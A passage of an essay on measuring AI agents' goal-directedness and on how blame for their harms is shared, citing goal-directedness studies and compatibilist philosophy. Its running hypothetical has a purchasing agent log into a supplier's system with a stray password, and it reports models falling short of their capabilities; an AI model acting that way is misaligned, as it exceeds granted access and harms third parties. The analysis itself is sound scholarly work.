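3. Compare the average utility of that prediction with what the system actually achieves.
4. Raise β if the system does better than the prediction and lower it if the system does worse.
5. Repeat until the two match, then calculate the score.

In the example with two offers, if the cheaper one has a utility of +1 and the more expensive one −1, the process ends at a β of about 1.1. When the goal is unknown, a neural network represents the utility function, and the algorithm adjusts the network as well as β. The search may miss the goal that fits best, so the result is only a lower bound on how goal-directed the system is.

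MacDermott and colleagues tried the algorithm in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which a simulated traveller has to reach a corner without falling off a cliff. Wind blows it towards the edge 30% of the time. When 10% of its moves were random, the traveller scored 2.4 for the goal the experimenters had set and 26.1 for the best-fitting goal the algorithm could find. Both scores fell almost to zero as the share of random moves rose to 90%.

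In another experiment, the researchers widened the target and used the optimal policy each time. The score for the official goal fell from 37.8 with a target of one square to 18.9 with four, because hitting an easier target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed between 32 and 36. The traveller always headed for the nearest squares, so a narrower goal than the official one explained its behaviour better.

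These experiments ran on a laptop, but MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be intractable for larger systems. They also note that it requires running different policies in the same environment, so an expert would need a working copy of the retailer's and the supplier's systems, not just the purchasing agent's logs.

### Whether language models do their best

A system can miss its goal because it is not trying or because it is not able. MEG does not separate the two, so a clumsy system that does all it can gets a low score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses the capabilities it has towards the goal it has been given:

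GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result within the model's capabilities − random result)

Suppose stacking two blocks at random gives a tower 15 cm high on average. If a model can measure blocks well enough to build an 18 cm tower but builds a 17 cm one, its goal-directedness score is 2/3, because it gained 2 of the 3 cm it could have gained over random stacking. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it builds as high a tower as its measuring ability allows.

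The tests take place in a text-based world with three, four or five blocks. A model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of about 10%. There are four main tasks:

- **Information gathering:** find the two tallest blocks and stack them.
- **Cognitive effort:** given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- **Plan and execute:** do the same and then build the towers, although a fifth of actions go wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt.
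- **Combined task:** plan and build the two towers without being told the heights.

To find out what a model can do, Everitt and colleagues tested it on each part of a task separately. For instance, they asked it only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which they added errors of that size to the true heights and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average result is how well the model would do on the full task if it measured as carefully as it did when measuring was its only job.

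Most of the eight models did worse than that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. They seemed to fall slightly short on information gathering and on the combined task, though the gap was too small to be certain. Gemini 1.5 Pro came closest to them. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but no better than the others when it was part of a larger one, which lowered their scores. The remaining models were Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

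Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, then built a poor tower without doing so. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level it was capable of.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and mostly in that order on a separate test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. This is the best evidence that the score reflects something stable about a model, although all of it comes from stacking blocks. The method also assumes that small tasks need less motivation than large ones. Everitt and colleagues checked with the Gemini models whether conversation length explained the poorer results, and in most cases it was not the main reason.

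Their score covers only the goal in the instructions, not any other goal a model might have picked up in training. If the purchasing agent scored close to 1 for "cut supply costs", that would show it was doing what the retailer had asked as well as it could, so the retailer would find it hard to use the score as evidence that the agent was acting on its own behalf.

### Newer models, and a look inside

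Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were among the newest of the eight models, which may be a sign that goal-directedness is rising. But the tests date from March and April 2025, and they excluded reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, because those models often invented the environment's replies. Two models already scored near the top of the scale, so today's much stronger systems might all score about 1, in which case the test couldn't rank them.

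*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a newer but small model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The model was given a text map of a grid and told to walk to a goal square. 97% of its moves were optimal on grids 7 squares wide, and 79% were optimal on grids 15 squares wide. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to the look of particular maps.

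The model was easier to distract with objects that looked useful. When a key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model fetched the key and succeeded every time. When the researchers made the key useless by removing the door, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned in training that keys lead to progress in games.

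They also trained small classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activations and used them to reconstruct a rough map of where the model seemed to represent itself, the goal and the walls. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. More than half of the apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have come from errors in the model's representation of the grid.

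This is a good reason not to rely on behaviour alone, but the probes also have weaknesses. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than they fitted the reconstructed map. When the researchers altered the activations in one layer at a time, the model's choices did not change, so the researchers have not yet shown that the map guides its behaviour.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's errors into bias, where an agent makes the same wrong choice each time it repeats a task, and variance, where its wrong choices are scattered. Consistent pursuit of a wrong goal would look like bias. The paper reports that variance made up a larger share of frontier models' errors the longer they spent reasoning and acting. In several settings, larger models were less coherent in this sense than smaller ones. A related worry is goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from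 its original objective over time (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*).

These results concern errors, and a model that seldom fails may still be strongly goal-directed. But they count against the assumption that an agent that works for longer is more goal-directed throughout. Nobody seems to have applied the same measure of goal-directedness to successive generations of deployed agents and found the steady rise assumed in premise 2.

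### One behaviour, many goals

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, mainly because the same behaviour fits many goals. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or not to be hungry. It might want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. An observer can keep adding detail to the goal without contradicting anything the mouse has done.

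The purchasing case has the same problem. The agent's login is consistent with any of three goals: "cut costs", "cut costs by any available means" and "make the recorded prices as low as possible". The retailer asked only for the first. Whether the agent seems to have followed its instructions could depend on which goal an expert tests.

MacDermott and colleagues had conceded much of this before Rajcic and Søgaard wrote. They say that MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables. If the variables are a system's own actions, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score. Measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would therefore reveal little, so they prefer variables that exclude the system's own actions. They also say that a low score may mean only that the observer measured the wrong thing. The effect can be large,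 since the same behaviour in CliffWorld received scores of 2.4 and 26.1.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) gives a more direct reply, arguing that MEG makes the observer's interpretation explicit by tying each score to candidate goals. This is a fair answer to the charge of subjectivity, because two experts who agree on the environment, the variables and the candidate goals will calculate the same score, and an expert who chose convenient variables has to disclose them. But this answer doesn't help when the experts disagree about the variables, as experts hired by opposite sides probably would.

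Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's other objections are weaker. They point out that if there is no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way to get it as any other. MEG gives every policy a score of zero in that case, which seems right for a measure of evidence. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and found that a classifier could not tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly. But Arghal and colleagues did recover relevant information from activations, and two artificial sorting tasks are a narrow basis for a claim about goals in general. The experiment does support the more modest claim that different networks can carry out the same task in different ways, so a probe that works on one vendor's product may fail on another's.

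Their objection about several agents is harder to answer. MEG treats everything outside the system as a fixed environment. But if two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. Commercial agents bargain with other firms' agents, so this problem is likely to be common.

Behaviour is also a limited guide to what a system will do in new circumstances. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how well an observer who knows only an agent's past behaviour can predict what it will do in a new environment. The bounds apply even if the observer correctly assumes that a model of the world guides the agent. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in MEG, since two almost identical policies can have very different scores if one early choice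 leads them into different parts of the environment. The purchasing agent may never have come across a stray password before, so a score from its ordinary work would be of little use in predicting what it would do with one.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that these measures may be useful if people state the assumptions and keep to suitable settings. They propose putting agents in realistic simulations and observing what they do, without trying to establish what the agents want. They recognise that a simulation may not resemble real use, particularly as the uses of AI keep changing.

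For the supplier, a simulation would probably be more useful than any score. An expert could run the purchasing agent a thousand times in a copy of the retailer's system, with a password left where the agent could find it, and count how often it logged in. If it did so in 300 runs, the vendor would find it hard to argue that the login was unforeseeable, however goal-directed the agent was.

### What a court would need

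If the vendor still offered a score as a reason to reduce its share of responsibility, the score would have to describe the purchasing agent as the retailer used it, with its instructions, tools and permissions, and not just the underlying model. It would also have to be measured under conditions like those in which the harm happened. The court would want to know how often the method gives wrong answers and who chose the variables. Published tests on grids and blocks provide none of this. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that researchers have no agreed standard of correctness to check the scores against.

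The score would also have to separate the agent's contribution from that of the people behind it, and none of the measures does this. The retailer supplied the goal of cutting costs, and the vendor's training produced the agent's tendency to pursue it. The agent could score high even if the two companies had together determined everything that mattered.

Even a reliable score would have no legal effect unless a legal rule gave it one, and calling a system an "agent" does not supply that rule. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that agents in computer science are tools that increase what people can do, while an agent in law extends the legal personality of the person it acts for. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) also notes that the definitions differ. An expert could therefore prove that the purchasing agent was strongly goal-directed without proving that it was anyone's agent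 in the legal sense.

MacDermott and colleagues and Everitt and colleagues hope their scores will help developers and regulators track AI systems, but neither group reports a ruling or regulation that has relied on one. The rules and guidance described so far do not use these scores. Singapore's framework grades agents by when a person has to approve their actions, which an inspector can check without calculating anything. California's AB 316 makes no exception for highly goal-directed AI.

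## Compatibilist control and blame for AI agents

Premise 3 is that responsibility follows agency. Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system cannot be responsible because it cannot choose to act otherwise. Whether this is a good reason depends on an old dispute over whether people must be able to act otherwise to be responsible for what they do.

### Why being programmed is not an excuse by itself

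Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. If it is true, then in one sense nobody seems able to act otherwise than they do. Incompatibilists conclude that nobody in a deterministic world would be free or responsible, while compatibilists think that people could still be both. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, cites a survey in which almost 60% of professional philosophers describe themselves as compatibilists.

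Compatibilism matters here because the same standard has to apply to people and machines. A thief is not excused merely because her genes and upbringing caused her to steal, so the purchasing agent is not excused merely because training caused it to log in to the supplier's system. Excusing the agent requires some other difference between it and the thief.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known argument that people can be responsible for an act even if they could not have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) retells his 1969 example. Jones has decided to shoot Smith. Black also wants Smith dead, and has secretly arranged to take control of Jones if Jones shows any sign of wavering. Jones never wavers, and shoots Smith for his own reasons. He could not have done otherwise, because Black would have stepped in, yet he seems as much to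 blame as any other murderer. Philosophers still disagree about whether the example succeeds. If it does, Porter and colleagues cannot excuse AI systems merely because the systems are unable to choose otherwise.

But the failure of one excuse is not enough to make something blameworthy. A thermostat's settings cause what it does, and nobody blames thermostats. Compatibilists therefore have to explain what responsible people have that thermostats lack.

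### What compatibilists require

Thomas Hobbes thought that people are free when they do what they want and nothing stands in their way. This definition is too broad, since a person acting on hallucinations may be doing exactly what she wants.

Frankfurt's solution was to look at which desires people want to act on. In his example, two addicts take a drug that neither can resist. The unwilling addict wishes he did not act on his craving, while the willing addict is glad that he does. For Frankfurt, only the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will, because he acts on the desire he wants to act on. A purchasing agent that checked its plans against a rule from its developer would have a similar structure, but it is unclear whether the rule would be something the agent wants. The philosopher Gary Watson raised a related problem about people. Someone can feel alienated from a higher-order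 desire too, so it is not obvious why that desire should represent the real person.

P. F. Strawson started instead from how people respond to one another. In his view, to hold someone responsible for a wrong is to be disposed to certain emotions: resentment if you are the victim, indignation if you are an onlooker, guilt if you did it yourself. People feel these "reactive attitudes" in response to the ill will they see in an action. R. Jay Wallace later asked when such attitudes are fair. "I did not see you there" is an excuse because the speaker did not violate the relevant obligation. Severe mental illness can be an exemption because it is unreasonable to make moral demands of someone who cannot understand or meet them. The supplier may well feel angry with the purchasing agent, but on Wallace's view the anger is fair only if the agent can understand and act on moral demands.

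Many philosophers regard John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account as the best compatibilist theory. They distinguish regulative control, the power both to do something and to refrain, from guidance control, which Jones had even though Black was waiting to intervene. Guidance control depends on the mechanism that actually produces the action, such as Jones's own deliberation. A supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* explains the two requirements for guidance control.

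One requirement is that the mechanism must be moderately reasons-responsive. It must be receptive, meaning that it recognises a sensible pattern of reasons, including some moral ones, and reactive, meaning that it can act on reasons it recognises. If Matilda, who is enjoying a dance, would stop for $1,000 but not for $1,001, something would be wrong with her grasp of reasons. If she hears that her mother has been hurt, admits that she ought to go, and keeps dancing, she can still be to blame for staying, because the same mechanism responds to plenty of other reasons.

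An engineer could test the purchasing agent in a similar way by repeating the task with a note saying that the password belongs to the supplier, or that using it would be a crime. An agent that stopped only when the note was in capital letters would be like the dancer with a price of exactly $1,000.

The mechanism must also be the agent's own. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people come to own their mechanisms by taking responsibility for them. People do this when they see that their actions make a difference in the world, accept that others may fairly resent or praise them for those actions, and form these beliefs in an appropriate way, without brainwashing or trickery.

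### Degrees of reasons-responsiveness

Fischer and Ravizza describe a threshold for responsibility that an agent either reaches or does not. In *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, Coates and Swenson (2012) point out that people also hold one another more or less responsible. They propose that an agent's degree of responsibility depends on how able it is to recognise and react to reasons. Kaiserman (2020) similarly proposes, in *Reasons-sensitivity and degrees of free will*, that an action is free to the extent that the agent was sensitive to the reasons for or against it. In *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, Nelkin (2016) focuses on how blame varies with the difficulty of doing the right thing. Someone who fails to swim through rapids to save a stranger deserves less blame, if any, than someone who fails to throw a rope.

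Some invented numbers show how such a theory might apply to AI. Engineers put a purchasing agent in 100 situations where there is a decisive reason to stop. It recognises the reason in 90 of them and stops in 60, all of them cases where it recognised the reason. Then

receptivity = 90/100 = 0.9

reactivity = 60/90 ≈ 0.67

and the product of the two is 0.6, the overall rate at which it stops when it should. Now suppose that a second agent recognises the reason in only 60 situations but stops in all of those.

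| | Recognises the reason and stops | Recognises it and carries on | Does not recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Second agent | 60 | 0 | 40 |

A retailer that looked only at how often the agents stopped could not choose between them. But if two employees had these records, their manager would probably judge them differently, and might give the first a warning and the second more training. The first knowingly did the wrong thing 30 times, while the second made 40 mistakes but never ignored a reason she had noticed.

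A success rate does not determine how much blame a particular act deserves. An agent might recognise nearly every forged invoice yet be unable to see what is wrong with using a stray password, so its receptivity could be 0.9 overall and close to zero for the act that harmed the supplier. Coates and Swenson avoid this problem by asking how different the circumstances would have had to be for the agent to recognise and act on the reason. If a one-line reminder would have stopped the login, the agent was far more responsive than if only a locked system would have stopped it.

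Language models sometimes seem to recognise a reason without acting on it, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did when it skipped the extra measurements in the block-stacking test. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reports a looser parallel, using questions about patients who smoked, drank, took drugs or ate badly. The models judged the patients' responsibility much as people did, but did not act on that judgement when making healthcare decisions. This may not be a failure of reactivity, since there are good reasons not to let blame influence medical care.

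These theories support only a narrow version of premise 3. If they are right, responsibility increases with the ability to recognise and act on reasons, provided that the agent owns its mechanism and reaches the threshold for being responsible. On these theories, increasing other components of agency does not increase responsibility. With access to a hundred more systems, the purchasing agent could do more damage but would be no better at recognising why it should leave other companies' prices alone.

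### The case that some AI systems have free will

List argues that a system has free will if it meets three conditions.

- **Intentional agency:** it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires or intentions are what make the difference to what it does.

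He decides whether a system meets them by asking whether the best explanation of its behaviour has to treat it as choosing between options. This test excludes thermostats and chess computers, because a simpler mechanical explanation works just as well. It may not exclude a system so complex that in practice nobody could explain its behaviour without mentioning its goals.

List argues that even a program running on deterministic hardware can meet the second condition, because what is possible depends on the level of description. A complete description of every circuit may allow only one next step, but if we describe the same system as a buyer with a budget, a goal and two offers, it could accept either offer. He thinks this second level is the one that matters for free will, and he makes the same argument about people and their brains.

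The purchasing agent had causal control over logging in to the supplier's system if its goal of cutting costs made the difference. This means that it would not have logged in without that goal, and that it would log in again with the same goal in similar circumstances. List does not require the system to be conscious. Nor does he think that acting only when prompted, as many systems do, rules out agency, since an animal that hibernates is still an agent for the rest of the year.

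The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a problem for List's account of alternatives. If the same beliefs and goals could lead to either of two actions, depending on physical details the agent does not control, which one happens seems to be luck. Language models illustrate the problem. Developers often let them select each word partly at random, so a purchasing agent could use the password on one run and ignore it on the next. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that such randomness makes a system harder to predict but does not make it the author of its actions. That seems right, but List can agree, because he does not base free will on unpredictability. He still needs to explain why the outcome is the agent's choice rather than luck.

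In 2025 the Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher Frank Martela applied the three conditions to two agents built on language models: Voyager, which plays Minecraft, and Spitenik, an invented assassin drone. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports that he found generative AI meets all three. Martela calls this functional free will. According to ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, he judges it by behaviour because nobody can observe another being from the inside.

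Neuroscience News took Martela's work to imply that autonomy may shift moral accountability "from developers to AI agents". List's theory does not support that inference. He says that free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, which also requires a capacity for moral thought. On his view, a fox could freely choose to take a hen and still not be to blame.

### Understanding, ownership and guilt

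The fox lacks moral understanding, and several writers think that AI systems lack it too. Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, holds that moral agents must be able to reflect on their actions, evaluate their reasons and act on the result. She doesn't require them to be human, since she counts some organisations as moral agents, but she thinks that AI systems lack the "reflexive autonomy" they would need. She made this judgement in May 2024 and says that it will need reassessing as the technology develops.

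Keshet's more specific reason is that a language model may assert in one conversation that people should keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two positions or treat either as binding. Testing for these abilities is fair, but results can differ between models, and many people would do badly.

Keshet also claims more broadly that models follow statistical patterns and therefore cannot respond to reasons. This argument is much weaker, because a description of a person's neurons also leaves out reasons, and List's point about levels of description applies equally to people and models. Keshet's account of training also covers only learning to predict the next word. It omits reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers or actions and developers reward the better ones. Reinforcement learning may not give a model any moral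 understanding, but we cannot conclude that a model has none just because it once learned to predict text.

Ownership is a harder requirement for AI systems to meet. Keshet argues that even compatibilists should deny that language models are responsible, because the models do not regard their outputs as their own or stand by them as commitments. The purchasing agent could write "I accept responsibility for the login", but its vendor could train it to write that about anything. Fischer and Ravizza's account requires that the agent believe it is responsible and that it came to believe this in an appropriate way.

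Critics of Fischer and Ravizza object that a person could escape responsibility by never seeing himself as responsible. The result would be even stranger with AI, since a vendor could decide whether its product was capable of bearing blame by choosing whether to train it to see itself as responsible.

Another objection is that AI systems cannot suffer from being blamed. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List, accepts his conditions as necessary but not sufficient. It argues that strong free will requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of values, which requires consciousness and the emotions Strawson described. On this view, current AI has none of these, and moral responsibility is a level beyond strong free will.

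An agent's inability to feel blame does not by itself settle whether it can be blamed, since people blame the dead. But the dead could once feel guilt and care about the people they hurt. If the purchasing agent never could, it is hard to see its login as an expression of ill will towards the supplier, and Strawson thought resentment was a response to ill will.

### The developer as manipulator

Even if a future AI agent understood moral reasons and met the other compatibilist conditions for responsibility, its developer would have made it that way. Derk Pereboom's four-case argument suggests that this is enough to excuse the agent. In all four cases, someone commits a murder while meeting the compatibilist conditions.

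1. Manipulators control each of her decisions by stimulating her brain electronically.
2. Manipulators program her psychology long in advance, and she lives an apparently normal life until the murder.
3. Strict indoctrination during her childhood and youth makes her someone who will commit the murder.
4. She grows up normally in a deterministic world.

Pereboom thinks that she is clearly not responsible in case 1, and that no case differs from the next in any relevant way. He concludes that she is also not responsible in case 4, and that the same is true of anyone whose actions are determined by causes beyond their control.

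Putting the developer in the manipulator's place gives an argument about AI:

1. If someone installs an agent's goals and ways of reasoning, and these cause it to do wrong, the agent is not responsible for the wrong, even if it meets the compatibilist conditions.
2. Training an AI agent is no different in any relevant respect from installing its goals and ways of reasoning.

Conclusion: an AI agent is not responsible for wrongs that its training causes.

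This argument is easier to defend than Pereboom's because it does not have to extend to case 4. Someone could accept it and still believe that ordinary people are responsible for what they do. Training an AI agent also resembles case 2 much more closely than bringing up a child does.

Frankfurt would reject premise 1. He held that if a manipulator gives someone a whole new character, that person is responsible for what they then choose to do. Everyone is shaped by circumstances they did not choose, and he thought it irrelevant whether those circumstances include another person's plan. On this view, an AI agent with the right kind of mind could be fully responsible despite its training. Anyone who accepts this view must say the same about the woman in Pereboom's first case, which many people will find very hard to accept.

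Compatibilists who reject that implication usually argue that an agent's history matters to its responsibility. In an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, brainwashers work on Beth overnight until she is psychologically almost a copy of Ann. The next day Beth acts exactly as Ann would, but she acquired her new values without any chance to assess them. Fischer and Ravizza would say that Beth does not own the mechanism behind her actions, whereas people who grow up normally come to own theirs.

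According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pereboom can adapt his cases so that the manipulators also cause the process by which the woman takes responsibility. Fischer grants that she is morally responsible in the first three cases but argues that, because of the manipulation, she is not blameworthy.

Appealing to history supports blaming ordinary people more than it supports blaming AI. Children don't choose their first values either, but they can question them as they grow up and sometimes abandon them. A model with frozen weights can reconsider its plans during a task, but it cannot make lasting changes to the values it got from training. Most compatibilists who excuse Beth should therefore be reluctant to blame the purchasing agent. They might think differently about a system that spent years revising its own values in response to experience and argument.

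Pereboom's manipulators wanted the murder, whereas nobody at the vendor wanted the login. If Beth or the woman in case 1 is excused because someone else was using her, then the purchasing agent does not have that excuse, although an agent deliberately trained to break into suppliers' systems would. Pereboom would say that the manipulators' intentions don't matter and that the woman is excused because she had no control over the causes of her action.

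### Whether the designer's blame would fall

Even if the purchasing agent deserved some blame, the vendor would not necessarily deserve less. Frankfurt wrote in 1971 that if someone deliberately turns another person into a willing addict, both may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, though neither is solely responsible. Similarly, people who disagree about whether Pereboom's murderer is responsible can agree that her manipulators are, because they planned a killing and brought it about, and her state of mind doesn't make that less bad.

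How much blame the vendor deserves depends on what its people knew, intended and could have prevented. Suppose its engineers saw the agent use passwords it happened to find during testing and released it anyway. If the agent understood that using them was wrong, people might have a reason to blame the agent too, but the engineers would be no less to blame, because they would have made the same decision with the same evidence.

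Parents answer for less as their children grow up, but they also lose control over them. They stop deciding where a son lives, what he may do and whom he sees, and they cannot retrain him. A vendor that can update its AI agent, and a retailer that sets the agent's goals and permissions, still have that kind of control, so the comparison with parents does not show that they should answer for less.

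An agent's responsiveness to reasons can affect the vendor's blame in another way. If careful tests showed that the agent recognised and obeyed nearly every reason to stop, the vendor would have had less cause to expect the login, and its engineers might deserve less blame for releasing the agent. That would be true even if the agent could not itself be blamed, just as a manufacturer deserves less blame when a well-tested brake fails. But if the vendor knew that its agent stopped in only 60 of 100 situations where it should have, the 30 situations in which the agent recognised the reason to stop but carried on would count against the vendor too.

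## Whether responsibility for a harm is a fixed sum

Frankfurt's view that two people can both be fully responsible for the same thing contradicts premise 4, that *D* + *P* + *A* always adds up to the same total. Philosophers who write about AI have challenged the premise too. Some think the total can fall to zero when a machine acts autonomously, because people lose responsibility and the machine cannot take it on. Others think the total grows with the number of people involved.

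### The responsibility-gap argument

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) notes that people hold the manufacturer responsible if a candle explodes, but hold the user responsible if he burns down his house with a candle that worked normally. He explains both judgements by who had control. He then considers machines that learn in use, such as an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias thinks that in a growing number of such cases nobody has enough control to be responsible.

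Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who would be responsible if an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombed soldiers who had laid down their weapons. He considers the designers, the officer who sent the aircraft and the machine, and rejects all three. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, quotes what he calls the classic statement of the argument, in which Sparrow says that designers and commanders become less responsible as weapons become more autonomous. Sparrow adds that a machine cannot be responsible because nobody can punish it, and that blaming the officer would sometimes mean blaming him for things he did not control.

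Together, Matthias and Sparrow give this argument:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
2. Nobody has enough control over a machine that learns or decides for itself.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. Someone ought to be responsible for a serious harm.

Conclusion: autonomous machines create responsibility gaps.

Sparrow also relies on an extreme version of the fixed-sum idea. He writes that when an agent acts autonomously, "it is not possible to hold anyone else responsible for its actions". But a contract killer acts autonomously, and people still hold the customer responsible for the murder. Unlike the customer, the officer did not want the atrocity and may not have expected it. Those facts may excuse him, but the machine's autonomy does not. If Sparrow is right that people lose responsibility while the machine gains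 none, the total has fallen, so premise 4 is false.

### Replies to the gap argument

Matthias asks for a very demanding kind of control. He dismisses statistics, arguing that knowing how well 97% of lifts perform guarantees nothing about a particular lift. But a company needs an error rate to decide whether a product is safe enough to sell, and Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. His argument also fits today's AI agents less well than it fits his lifts. A model with frozen weights does not keep changing after release, so the vendor can test the same model that its customers will use, though not every set of instructions and tools they will give it.

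The philosopher Sven Nyholm denies that people lack control over autonomous machines. In one of his examples, an adult and a child rob a bank together. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the robbery was the adult's idea, and the adult supervises and would step in if necessary. Nyholm thinks the adult is the responsible one, and that military robots and self-driving cars are in a similar position to the child. People choose the machines' goals, watch how they perform, and stop or update them when the results are unsatisfactory. He thinks the difficult question is which people are most responsible. He would ask who can stop the machine, who monitors it, whose preferences it follows, and who understands roughly how it works.

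Kropp and Renner argue similarly in *Automation, Co-Agency and Responsibility* that a robot in automated healthcare acts only together with the people who deploy and maintain it. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke answers Sparrow by looking for responsibility within the military chain of command.

In the purchasing case, the retailer chose the goal and could have switched the agent off, and the vendor could retrain it. But if the agent made thousands of decisions overnight and nobody read the logs until morning, nobody was actually supervising the login. Nyholm's reply then has to rest on the retailer's earlier decision to let the agent run unwatched. That seems fair. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash because he chose to drink, even if he could no longer steer properly when it happened.

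The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes the claim that machines cannot be punished. But even if machines can never be responsible for a harm, there is a responsibility gap only if no person is responsible for it either.

Daniel Tigard argues that there is no responsibility gap, because responsibility is a richer and more flexible notion than Matthias assumes. Peter Königs and, in later work, Danaher do not think that gaps are necessarily a problem. Sparrow argues that they matter in war, because we owe it even to our enemies that someone takes responsibility for killing them, and because their relatives are entitled to know who did it and why. He accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents in war, but thinks it is wrong to use a weapon that typically causes deaths for which nobody is responsible.

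Whether a gap matters probably depends on the harm. Few people need someone to blame for a missed meeting, and Matthias notes that societies already spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. The families of the bombed soldiers have a much stronger claim to an answer about who is to blame, which money would not satisfy. The supplier's case is closer to the executive's, since the supplier mainly wants its losses back. *Closing the Responsibility Gap* (2025) proposes that when nobody seems responsible, responsibility should go mainly to people who had prior control and expected to benefit personally. That looks like a sensible way to decide who should bear a cost, but expecting to benefit does not make anyone deserve blame.

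Gaps can also arise without AI. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, cites a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found that the company was extremely sloppy, but the courts failed to identify individuals who were seriously enough at fault. If the courts were right, a terrible harm can involve very little individual blame, and there is no fixed amount that has to go to somebody. (Someone could reply that the company itself deserved the rest.)

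### Responsibility abundance

A harm can leave a gap in one kind of responsibility but not in another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps, only one of which is in culpability, or blame. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, focuses on who owes an explanation and argues that harm from AI leaves an abundance of responsible people.

On his account, people owe an explanation if they caused or helped to cause a harm of a kind they were obliged to guard against, even if they did nothing wrong. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The parents can reasonably ask the driver what happened, and he would be callous to reply that the death had nothing to do with him.

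In one of Kiener's AI cases, an engineer called Carol designs driving software that speeds up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. The car's owner, Dan, fits tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. Neither choice alone would have caused a crash, but together they cause one. Both Carol and Dan owe the victims an explanation, and in a realistic case, testers, regulators and interface designers would too. A person either owes an explanation or doesn't, so involving more people doesn't cancel anyone's obligation, though Kiener allows that some people may have a stronger obligation than others.

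Kiener thinks this abundance creates a dilemma, because it is impractical to hold everyone responsible and unjust to single out a few. The claim of injustice seems overstated. An investigator would have good reason to question the retailer's head of purchasing, who approved the agent's access, before a contractor who designed one screen. Kiener also suggests that a good system for obtaining answers would remove the need for blame, except where it uncovered fault, though the families in Sparrow's case might well disagree.

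Kiener's account of explanations does not show that blame works in the same way, so he draws on Michael Zimmerman, who wrote that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". Zimmerman's reason is that the presence of another wrongdoer is neither an excuse nor a justification. If two assassins shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither can claim to have committed half a murder. Kiener also cites Kaiserman's principle that how responsible someone is depends only on facts about that person, the outcome and the relation between them.

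The answer is less clear if it took both bullets to kill the man. According to Kiener, the philosopher Sara Bernstein thinks it depends on what it means to cause something. If it means transferring energy, each assassin did less than one whose bullet was enough by itself. But each did more if it means making a difference, because the man would have lived if either had held fire. Even if each assassin is less responsible, the other's responsibility is not the reason, since the first would have contributed exactly as much if a falling roof tile had replaced the second bullet.

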